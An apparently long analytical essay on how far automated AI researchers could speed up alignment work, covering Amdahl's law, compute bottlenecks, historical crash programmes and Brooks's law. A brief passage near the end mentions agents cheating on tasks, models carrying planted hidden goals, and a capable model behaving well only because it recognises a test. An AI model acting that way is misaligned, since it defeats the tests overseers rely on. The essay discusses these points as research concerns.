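When a profession grows quickly, it usually has to take in less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. The share of the workforce in research tripled over that time, so by their estimate total research ability relative to the size of the workforce rose to only about 1.5 times its 1960 level. They infer ability from earnings using an economic model, based partly on evidence that people who left research for other work had earned less than those who stayed. They also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy change expanded enrolment.

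Every copy of a model is equally able, so some of the historical slowdown should not apply to AI researchers, and an estimate of λ based on the number of researchers may be too low for them. Ekerdt and Wu find that separating out the decline in researchers' average ability nearly doubles the long-run growth that standard models predict.

Copies can also share what they learn more easily than human researchers can. Human researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, and much of their skill is never written down. An AI workforce can keep a complete record that any copy can search, but reading it still takes time and computing power. If 1,000 copies each write one page a day and read everyone else's, together they read about a million pages a day. 10,000 copies would read about 100 million. Beyond a certain size, someone has to decide what each copy reads, and a bad choice brings back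 the problem that Chu and Evans describe.

Human scientists also need publications and jobs, which pushes them towards safe topics and results that look good. A copy of an AI model has no career to protect, so its operator can have it spend a month checking someone else's result or pursuing an unfashionable idea that will probably fail. This advantage depends on training, because a model rewarded for papers that look finished may have much the same bias as human scientists.

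The main disadvantage of copies is that they think alike. The efforts of Soares's leaders didn't add up because each had different intuitions, but those differences also led them to explore many directions. A thousand copies of one model would be easier to organise behind a single approach, but more likely to all miss the same alternatives. Different instructions and some randomness in the model's word choice produce variety, but in experiments automated researchers still tended to converge on similar ideas.

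The earlier example shows how much this can lower the chance of success. With 300 independent directions and a 1% chance for each, the chance of at least one success was 95%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the model cannot come up with the right direction at all, and that otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but 300 attempts now succeed only 50% of the time, and 300,000 attempts do no better. Using models from different companies would help if they have different blind spots, but they may share many of them, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

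## What faster thinking buys when experiments take time

Faster thinking avoids overlap, and it also shortens work that extra copies cannot shorten at all because each step needs the result of the one before. But a fast thinker still has to wait for a slow experiment, and the wait can cancel most of the time saved.

### Work that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, who doubts that more alignment researchers means proportionally more progress, separates research that people can do in parallel from research that needs serial time. In his toy example, aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, which extra people cannot speed up. Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and the other 36 doing five short ones each, and 100,000 people would need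 just as long.

Researchers who thought 50 times faster and never had to wait would finish each 25-year piece in six months. So the example counts heavily against adding people, but it suggests that faster thinking would help, provided the 25 years were spent thinking.

Soares expects theory to be the most serial part of alignment research, especially the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds. He compares it to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have found without working alone for years to rebuild the basic ideas. He expects the study of how existing models behave to be the most parallel part, since many people can observe models at once. A theorist needs little except time to think, while an experimenter spends much of a project waiting for results. Having more AI researchers would therefore help most with experiments, while faster thinking would help most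 with theory.

Faster thinking may not shorten all the work that has to happen in sequence. Soares suspects that alignment may need several successive generations of researchers, and a human generation takes decades. A new copy of a model starts in seconds, but it has the same trained habits as the old one. If a fresh view requires a newly trained model, each generation of AI researchers takes at least as long as a training run.

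### Amdahl's law with a finite speedup

The simplest form of Amdahl's law treats the automated part of a job as instantaneous. A more realistic version gives it a finite speed. Let a project take one unit of time at human speed, and let *s* be the share of that time that nothing can shorten. The rest, 1 − *s*, goes *f* times faster and so takes (1 − *s*)/*f*. This gives:

compression factor = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*f*)

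If 20% of a project's time is fixed and the rest is thinking that goes 50 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.016 = 0.216 of its old time, so it finishes about 4.6 times faster. If only 2% is fixed, it finishes about 25 times faster.

| Share of time that stays fixed | Thinking 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14 | 20 |
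| 2% | 8.5 | 25 | 48 |
| None | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |

In the top row, raising the thinking speedup from 10 to 1,000 improves the result by less than half, while halving the waits for experiments would improve it far more.

A plan to fit 30 years of research into six months requires an overall speedup of 60 times, so the parts that do not speed up must total less than six months, or a sixtieth of the work. At 50 times human speed, the plan fails even with no waits, because the thinking alone takes more than seven months. At 100 times, the thinking takes 3.6 months, which leaves 2.4 months for everything else. The leading models of spring 2026 wrote at roughly four to seven times the speed of human thought, if human thought is counted as eight tokens per second. At that rate, 30 years of thinking would take at least four years.

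*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises the same objection to the AI 2027 forecast, which predicts that AI research will speed up enormously within a few years. A defender can reply that the forecast's later milestones require an AI to match the best humans at every research task, so no gap in its skills would remain to slow research down. That answers the part of the objection about missing skills, but the AI would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

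Missing skills still limit how much AI speeds up research. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that an AI model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive, because its weaker judgement elsewhere holds up the work. Economists call tasks that hold up the rest "weak links". In Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy, machines take over more and more tasks and growth accelerates, but output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, largely because people still do the remaining tasks.

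Amdahl's law is hard to use because *s* is hard to find. *AI's most important number has never been measured* makes this point about the share of knowledge work that must stay human. Every published estimate comes from studies of how people spend their time now, and none measures the minimum the work requires. Waiting time has the same problem. Timesheets can overstate *s*, because researchers often run an experiment when they could have worked out the answer with a week of thought, and a fast thinker would work it out instead. They can also understate *s*, because people do other work while an experiment runs. A three-month run barely delays a human team that has three months of other work to do, but a team working 50 times faster would finish that work in about two days and then have to wait.

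### What stays slow in alignment research

Training runs are the clearest case. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a large run can take three months or more. At three months each, two consecutive runs fill six months, leaving no time to think about the first before starting the second. Buying more chips allows more runs side by side but doesn't shorten each one, because some calculations in a run need the results of earlier ones, as the economist Phil Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run.

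Alignment researchers can avoid many of these long runs because they often adjust a finished model, which is much quicker than training one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say capability researchers might also avoid long runs by repeatedly improving the same model or by training more efficiently, but that it is unclear how far either can go.

Some experiments need large models even if they don't need long runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents did very well on an AI safety problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Each method that must be tested at full size lengthens the schedule by the duration of its test, unless researchers can test several at once.

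Researchers may also have to wait for the next model. If a method is meant to supervise a model that hides its intentions better than people do, researchers cannot run the final test until someone has built such a model. Until then, the copies can practise on weaker substitutes. If AI also speeds up capability research, researchers can run that test sooner, but they also have to align the new model sooner.

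Faster AI researchers don't make human review faster, and Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. Adding reviewers helps when the results are independent, but less when each project builds on a result that someone must approve first. Academic science has many more delays that depend on people and institutions. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to genetic data, hiring, visas and peer review, and says AI currently improves almost none of them. A company studying its own models avoids most of these delays, which is one reason to expect AI to speed up research there more than in biology.

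Theory on paper has much shorter waits. Imagine two projects that would each take a person a year:

- A proof needs 50 weeks of thinking and two weeks of checking by colleagues. At 50 times human speed it takes three weeks, a compression factor of 17.
- An experimental project needs 38 weeks of thinking and writing code, 12 weeks of runs that cannot overlap, and two weeks of review. It takes nearly 15 weeks, a factor of 3.5.

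If the theorist writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, the two weeks of checking may shrink to hours, which would bring the factor close to 50. But someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes the safety property people care about.

### The case that chips limit the speed of research

A laboratory is limited by its supply of chips as well as by how long each experiment takes. It can run only so many experiments at once, however many good ideas its researchers have. Researchers have debated this limit mostly in connection with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Much of the argument also applies to alignment experiments, because they run on the same chips.

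The dispute is over how easily thinking can replace computing power, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution between them. If the elasticity is 0, a laboratory with just enough researchers to keep its chips busy gains nothing from a hundred times as much thinking, because the chips run the same experiments as before. If it is between 0 and 1, better planning gets more out of each experiment, but only up to a ceiling. If it is 1 or above, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips.

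The standard formula, with equal weight on both inputs, is

speed of research = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *C* is computing power, *L* is the amount of thinking, both equal to 1 today, and ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. An elasticity of about 0.7 gives a ρ of −0.4. With the same chips and 100 times the thinking, *L*^ρ falls to 0.16. The average of 1 and 0.16 is 0.58, and raising that to the power −2.5 gives a speed of 3.9. Even with unlimited thinking, the speed would never pass 5.7.

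In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that faster thinking can speed up research only so far, because research also needs data from experiments. Of the areas of software they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. They acknowledged that this pattern does not show how far thought and experiments can replace each other, and that they knew of no good estimate for AI research. They therefore used one from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. At that value, they wrote, an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

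They also pointed out that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. That was reasonable evidence at the time, but it is less informative about 2026, because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

### The case that better researchers need fewer chips

Tom Davidson replied within months in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His best argument against the manufacturing figure is that economists usually estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while the forecast applies it across many orders of magnitude. He adds that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their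 work this way in days or weeks.

Factory data also measures the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster.

Davidson's most practical argument is that better researchers design experiments that need less compute. They can test ideas on smaller models, stop hopeless runs early and make the code more efficient. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency gains do not allow more of those. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's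 supply of chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress.

Davidson also finds the ceilings implausible. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that unlimited superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times faster than today. His objection rests on intuition, drawn partly from conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He still gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

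### What the estimates show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so they could see how strongly the companies shifted towards it. Companies that can easily replace one input with the other should shift a lot when relative prices change.

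They got two opposite answers. When they used computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace chips. When they used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

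With the same number of chips, or of large experiments for the near-zero estimate, the values in the dispute give these speeds:

| Elasticity | Basis | 100 times the thinking | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | AI companies, counting large experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | US manufacturing | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | Davidson's range, low end | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | Davidson's range, high end | 10 | 100 | None |
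| 2.58 | AI companies, counting computing power | 35 | 3,200 | None |

Both company estimates are weak evidence, partly because they rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, computing power cancels out in the second version, which also controls for training computing power, and the estimate depends only on how the number of employees changed. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather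 than one to three. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if it stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

The equal weights in the table are another assumption. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), give computing power a weight of about two-thirds. With that weight, 100 times as much thinking makes research less than five times faster, even if the elasticity is 1. They calculate that accounting for computing power cuts the returns to research to about a third, which is below the level at which progress would keep accelerating.

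*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a recent Epoch AI publication by a University of Chicago team, also tested the claim that small experiments are enough, by reviewing past algorithmic advances and running some small tests. It found that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a compatible result, in which the algorithms for training language models improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. Another possible explanation they give is that companies building ever larger models had good reason to look for methods that work best in large models. Past progress may therefore understate what researchers could do with small experiments if they had to rely on them.

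*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* (2026) points out that the formula itself describes only a single period, with fixed amounts of thinking and computing power. Over time, discoveries make the same chips more productive, so a low ceiling this month does not rule out a higher one next year. This helps alignment research when the model under study can stay the same size. It helps less when the question is about the most capable model available, because that model grows as efficiency improves.

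The disagreement was still unresolved in late 2026. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, call the evidence on computing power mixed. They say the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether experiments have to. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model from October, notes that experimental computing power could be a bottleneck but leaves it out. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of an explosion within three years on a fixed pool of chips at 10–20%, and said that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, puts it above 50%.

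A safety plan needs a certain compression factor, not an explosion. For experimental alignment work on a fixed number of chips, the middle rows of the table suggest planning for a four- to tenfold gain from 100 times as much useful thinking. The table assumes that today's mix of people and chips is balanced, so a group with idle chips and few people would gain more at first, and a group that already queues for chips would gain less. OpenAI's Superalignment team was apparently short of chips in this way, as the company routinely refused to give it more.

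Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to replace the borrowed elasticities with measurements. The best would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This is expensive with people but cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest way is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and with both. An alignment team could answer those questions about its own projects before anyone decides how to divide its chips between more copies and more experiments.

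## When crash programmes compressed science, and when they did not

Automated researchers would add a huge amount of labour to alignment almost at once. Governments have occasionally done something similar by giving one scientific goal a deadline, a large workforce and nearly all the money it could use. These crash programmes are a rough test of whether more labour and money speed up research. Nobody knows how long the work would have taken otherwise, so any estimate of how much time they saved is partly a guess.

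### Programmes that reached their goal

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, officially lasted from June 1942 to August 1947 and employed over 130,000 people, according to the National Park Service. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate.

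The basic discovery behind the atomic bomb came before the crash programme to build it. Two chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, according to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010). Within months, physicists knew that each split releases energy and spare neutrons, which might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. But they still lacked many of the numbers. In November 1941, a scientific committee could only estimate that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that best sustains the reaction.

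In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material was best, so they recommended all four. The leaders dropped one that November and built full-size plants for the rest without the usual pilot plants, accepting the breakdowns that followed. When the uranium plants ran into trouble in 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, revived a method that an earlier committee had rejected but that the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on for the Navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to start up a plant with 21 times as many columns as Abelson's.

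Plans for separating uranium-235 relied on improving the equipment as well as building more of it. In 1940 a single electromagnetic separator would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram. Early plans for the factory called for 2,000 units that would together collect 100 grams a day, or one gram per unit every 20 days. Using 2,000 units would multiply output by 2,000, while improvements to each unit were expected to multiply it by nearly 500,000.

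The bomb's design also changed late. The laboratory at Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun, but measurements showed that reactor-made plutonium would start reacting too early. On 17 July 1944 the leaders gave up the plutonium gun. A small group had already been working at low priority on implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Los Alamos reorganised around this method and successfully tested an implosion bomb 364 days after giving up the gun.

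Producing uranium-235 and plutonium set the pace for most of the project and took most of the money. In May 1941, before the crash programme, a committee judged that 1945 was the earliest a bomb could be ready, and the project delivered one that year. Germany had the same physics and a head start, but its government never formed a coherent strategy, and its scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start. Labour and money clearly mattered once the physics was known, but it was not yet known in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Enrico Fermi split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and four years passed before anyone understood what he had done.

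Apollo started from even firmer science, because engineers already had Newton's mechanics and working rockets. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, and anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed and come home. The first landing was in July 1969, and the last crew returned in December 1972. *10 Things You May Not Know About the Apollo Program* (Andrews, 2016) gives a peak workforce of about 34,000 NASA employees and 375,000 contractors. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* puts the total cost at $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

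Apollo could move only as fast as NASA could build and test reliable spacecraft. *The Program Management Concept*, part of a NASA history, explains that managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked. Since Kennedy had fixed the deadline and the crews' lives depended on reliability, NASA had to accept higher costs. Even so, a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967, and NASA flew no crew for the next 21 months.

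The Human Genome Project, led in the US by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reports that the project finished two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against a planned $3 billion. Thousands of researchers took part, and 20 centres did the sequencing. The researchers already knew the structure of DNA and had a method for reading it, and they defined success as fewer than one error per 10,000 letters.

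The speed of sequencing machines limited the pace of the Human Genome Project. Oak Ridge National Laboratory records that even in 1998 the project still needed a two- to threefold improvement. It finished only about 1.2 times faster than its 15-year plan, and it left the hardest part of the genome undone. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a later fact sheet, says that the 2003 sequence covered 92% of the genome. The technology of the time could not reliably read the remaining stretches, many of them highly repetitive, and another group completed them only in 2022.

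Covid-19 vaccines are the most dramatic case. Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised two vaccines that December. The previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's auditors, describes how the federal programme backed six candidates that used three technologies, two of which had never been in a licensed vaccine. Companies overlapped the stages of their trials and began large-scale manufacturing before they had results. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion.

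That year of fast progress followed decades of slower work. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traced American public funding for the underlying inventions back to 1985. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center gives the study's totals as at least $337 million up to 2019 and at least $31.6 billion during the pandemic. Only 8% of the pandemic spending paid for trials and vaccine development. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had also shown which protein to target.

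With that groundwork in place, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days. Testing took most of the remaining time, since researchers had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Both authorised vaccines were about 95% effective. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but four decades later there was still no licensed one. HIV mutates quickly and people almost never clear the infection naturally, so researchers had no natural immunity to copy.

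### Programmes that fell short

In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began the "war on cancer". Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's yearly budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $800 million in 1977. The effort was spread over many universities and hospitals and never had a clear end. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, had compared an all-out effort to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

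Spiegelman was largely right. Scientists did not yet know how a normal cell becomes cancerous, and they discovered only in 1976 that cancer-causing genes can start as ordinary genes of the body. Progress depended on how quickly they came to understand the disease. The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States kept rising until 1991 and then fell by about a third over three decades, partly because fewer people smoked. The money paid for much of the biology behind later treatments, but it took far longer than five years.

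Since the early 1950s, governments have funded research on controlled fusion, an attempt to generate power the way the Sun does. Physicists knew the nuclear reactions and the basic equations for hot gas in a magnetic field, but they could not predict the turbulence that lets the heat escape. To find out how the gas behaves under new conditions, they often have to build a larger machine, which can take more than a decade. Thousands of researchers now work on fusion. The largest project, ITER in France, has a budget of over €20 billion. Its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034.

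Fusion never had a crash programme, so it is not a clean test of one. A 1980 US law called for the fusion budget to double within seven years and for a demonstration plant around 2000, but Congress never provided the money. Supporters can fairly say that nobody knows what a full effort would have achieved.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million. Its central laboratory had around 100 researchers at its peak, and computer companies contributed others. The researchers aimed to build computers that could reason and converse, using logical rules and many processors working at once. The hardware worked, but ordinary computers improved so fast that there was little demand for special machines. Nobody knew how to get humanlike understanding out of logical rules, and more processors did not help, so researchers could meet speed targets without getting much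 closer to the project's larger purpose.

The Congressional Research Service calculates that American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars at its peak, from 1975 to 1980, about the same as Apollo's annual average. Most people judge the energy programme less successful. Apollo had one goal and one customer, the government. Energy researchers had to produce technologies that were varied, clean and cheap enough for private buyers, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

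### Why extra people can make a project later

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* he stated what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called it an outrageous oversimplification, but he had good reasons for it. New programmers must learn the system, usually from the people who are building it. Someone must also divide the work again, and a larger team spends more time communicating.

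Suppose ten programmers have five weeks of work left and their manager adds ten more people. For the first four weeks, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of one experienced programmer's time, so the team completes only 20 of the remaining 50 person-weeks. All 20 people then need another week and a half to do the rest, and the project finishes half a week late. With ten weeks of work left, the same hiring would have cut the time to eight weeks.

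Communication takes up a team's time for longer than training does. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for 100. If everyone spends 1% of their time on each colleague, a team of 50 does the work of about 25 people who spend no time communicating, and a team of 100 does the work of one.

Large projects divide the work so that most people never need to talk to each other. Many Manhattan Project workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. But at Los Alamos, where the scientists had to solve problems together, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that they share ideas freely.

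Brooks's law should apply less to AI researchers, because a new copy can learn the project from its records without interrupting anyone. But copies still have to coordinate when their tasks depend on each other, and the people who supervise them still have to learn each new line of work.

### What separates the two groups

Four features seem to distinguish the programmes that reached their goals:

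- **A settled theory.** Researchers know the principles well enough to list what they still have to measure or build.
- **A clear test of success.** People who disagree about the method can agree on whether it worked.
- **Separable parts.** Teams can work side by side and combine their results later.
- **Cheap failure.** A failed attempt costs money or time but leaves people able to try again.

The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

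| Programme | Settled theory | Clear test | Separable parts | Cheap failure | Step that set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Making bomb material |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Building and testing spacecraft |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sequencing speed |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large trials |
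| War on cancer | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Understanding the disease |
| Fusion | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Building large machines |
| Fifth Generation | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Knowing how to produce understanding |

Childhood leukaemia is an exception to this pattern. In the late 1940s nearly every child with the most common form died within months. By the late 1960s doctors at St Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis were curing about half of their patients, and the cure rate has since risen to around 90%. The doctors had no theory of what causes the disease, so they tried drugs in different combinations and doses. They could tell from blood and bone marrow samples within weeks whether a treatment was working, and they used the results of each trial to improve the next. A quick, reliable test can therefore partly make up for a missing theory. The work still took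 about 20 years, and the same approach did much less for most adult cancers.

The pattern also rests on a selected sample. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked. Far fewer remember the US programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which ran from 1946 to 1961, cost about $1 billion and never flew a plane on nuclear power. It too had a clear goal and relied on well-known physics. A proper test would list every large programme with a deadline and have experts rate each one's features without knowing how it ended.

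Hindsight also affects the ratings, because a theory looks more settled once the project that relied on it has succeeded. In late 1942 the chemical company DuPont thought the mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely, and many biologists doubted the Human Genome Project when it started. With seven cases and four features, it would also be easy to find a pattern by chance. Still, the lack of a settled theory is a good reason to doubt a schedule, because nobody can plan the steps to a goal without knowing roughly what they are.

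### Which side alignment falls on

Proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for alignment differ on how much of the groundwork already exists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the US government build models far more powerful than companies can yet afford, so that researchers can study their abilities years in advance. It also argues that releasing weak models early and learning from them has real benefits. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* instead describes a project that already has a fairly limited set of concepts, theories and tools to guide it, then works backwards to what researchers would need first.

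In terms of theory, alignment looks closer to cancer research in 1971 than to nuclear physics in 1942. Physicists in 1942 used small experiments to estimate *k*, the number of new splits each split nucleus causes. The reaction keeps itself going if *k* is at least 1, so they could calculate that a large enough pile of uranium and graphite would work before they finished building it. Alignment researchers have no similar number that they can measure in a small model and use to predict whether a much more capable one will be safe. The case for treating alignment as engineering anyway is that developers already know how to train models to follow instructions and can improve their methods with each new model. Engineers also built useful steam engines decades before anyone worked out thermodynamics.

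Some parts of alignment have clear tests. Researchers can count how often an agent cheats on a task, or plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether a method finds it. But a capable model might behave well only because it recognises the test. Alignment may also be a matter of degree, and people disagree about whose intentions should count. The leaders of a crash programme could choose a measurable target, as the genome researchers did, and still get good scores without solving the main problem, as happened with the Fifth Generation project.

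Nate Soares expects alignment theory to be harder to divide among researchers than experiments on existing models. The parts of the atomic bomb had specifications, such as how pure the uranium had to be, so one team could work without knowing much about what the others were doing. Nobody can yet write such specifications for the parts of an aligned superintelligence.

Researchers working with weak models can usually recover from a failure by deleting the bad model and training another. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the first attempt where they could not recover the "first critical try". The Manhattan Project faced something like this. Los Alamos never tested the complete uranium bomb before the attack on Hiroshima, because its scientists trusted the simple gun design and had tested the parts. They were less sure of implosion, so they insisted on a full test.

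A first try can therefore succeed without a full rehearsal if people understand the system well enough. Alignment researchers would need that understanding most for systems far more capable than any they have studied, which is where their theory is weakest. Supporters of automated research can reply that the AI workforce would do the groundwork as well as the final development, fitting something like the decades of research behind the Covid-19 vaccines into the schedule. Of the programmes discussed here, the war on cancer came closest to needing to compress groundwork in this way, and it missed its supporters' five-year target by decades.

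## When more attempts reach a missing idea, and when they do not

If alignment still lacks a settled theory, somebody has to think of one, and many people doubt that a larger workforce makes that much more likely. They often say that a thousand competent physicists do not add up to one Einstein. If none of those physicists can come up with the idea, hiring more of them won't produce it, and copies of one AI model are more alike than a thousand physicists are.

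Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that even a billion copies of today's models could keep producing breakthroughs on the hardest problems. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents get many problems solved sooner but help much less with harder ones, and the gains shrink quickly as the number of agents rises. He admits there is less data than he would like. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly doubts that hiring famous geniuses from other fields at $5 million each would produce great alignment work, partly because many of them made their names in fields where it is easy to tell good results from bad.

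### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the opposing moves. About 50,000 people took part, and more than 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, estimates that the voters had roughly 10^18 synapses (connections between brain cells), about ten thousand times Kasparov's 10^14. He takes Kasparov's win as a sign that human thinking scales badly with the number of people.

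Kasparov's game against the World Team is weaker evidence than it looks. Kasparov was reading the team's public forum during the game, while the team could not see his thinking, and Yudkowsky added a footnote conceding that this weakens the example substantially. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, even treats the game as a triumph for large groups. The World Team played far better than anyone would have expected from its members, and by Kasparov's account he gained a decisive advantage only after move 51. In an earlier game against a crowd, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had won easily.

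Nielsen attributes the difference to coordination. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the team's official advisers, collected the best suggestions from the forum and from stronger players and organized them into a public tree of moves and replies. Her own suggestion for move ten was a complete novelty, and Kasparov called it "an important contribution to chess", although he would normally have beaten her easily.

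AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) likewise finds that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. But the objection is about one exceptional person against many ordinary ones, and a single game cannot settle that. Some chess players who commented on Nielsen's essay think that a handful of strong players did nearly all the useful work, and that having a day for each move removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

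Yudkowsky expects AIs to scale better than the World Team did, because they could copy the skill of their best player to all the others. If the World Team could have done this, its thousands of players would still have been weaker than Kasparov. Whether they could beat him would have depended on how often one of them found a move as good as his.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt finds the idea. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. So at least one succeeds with chance

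1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

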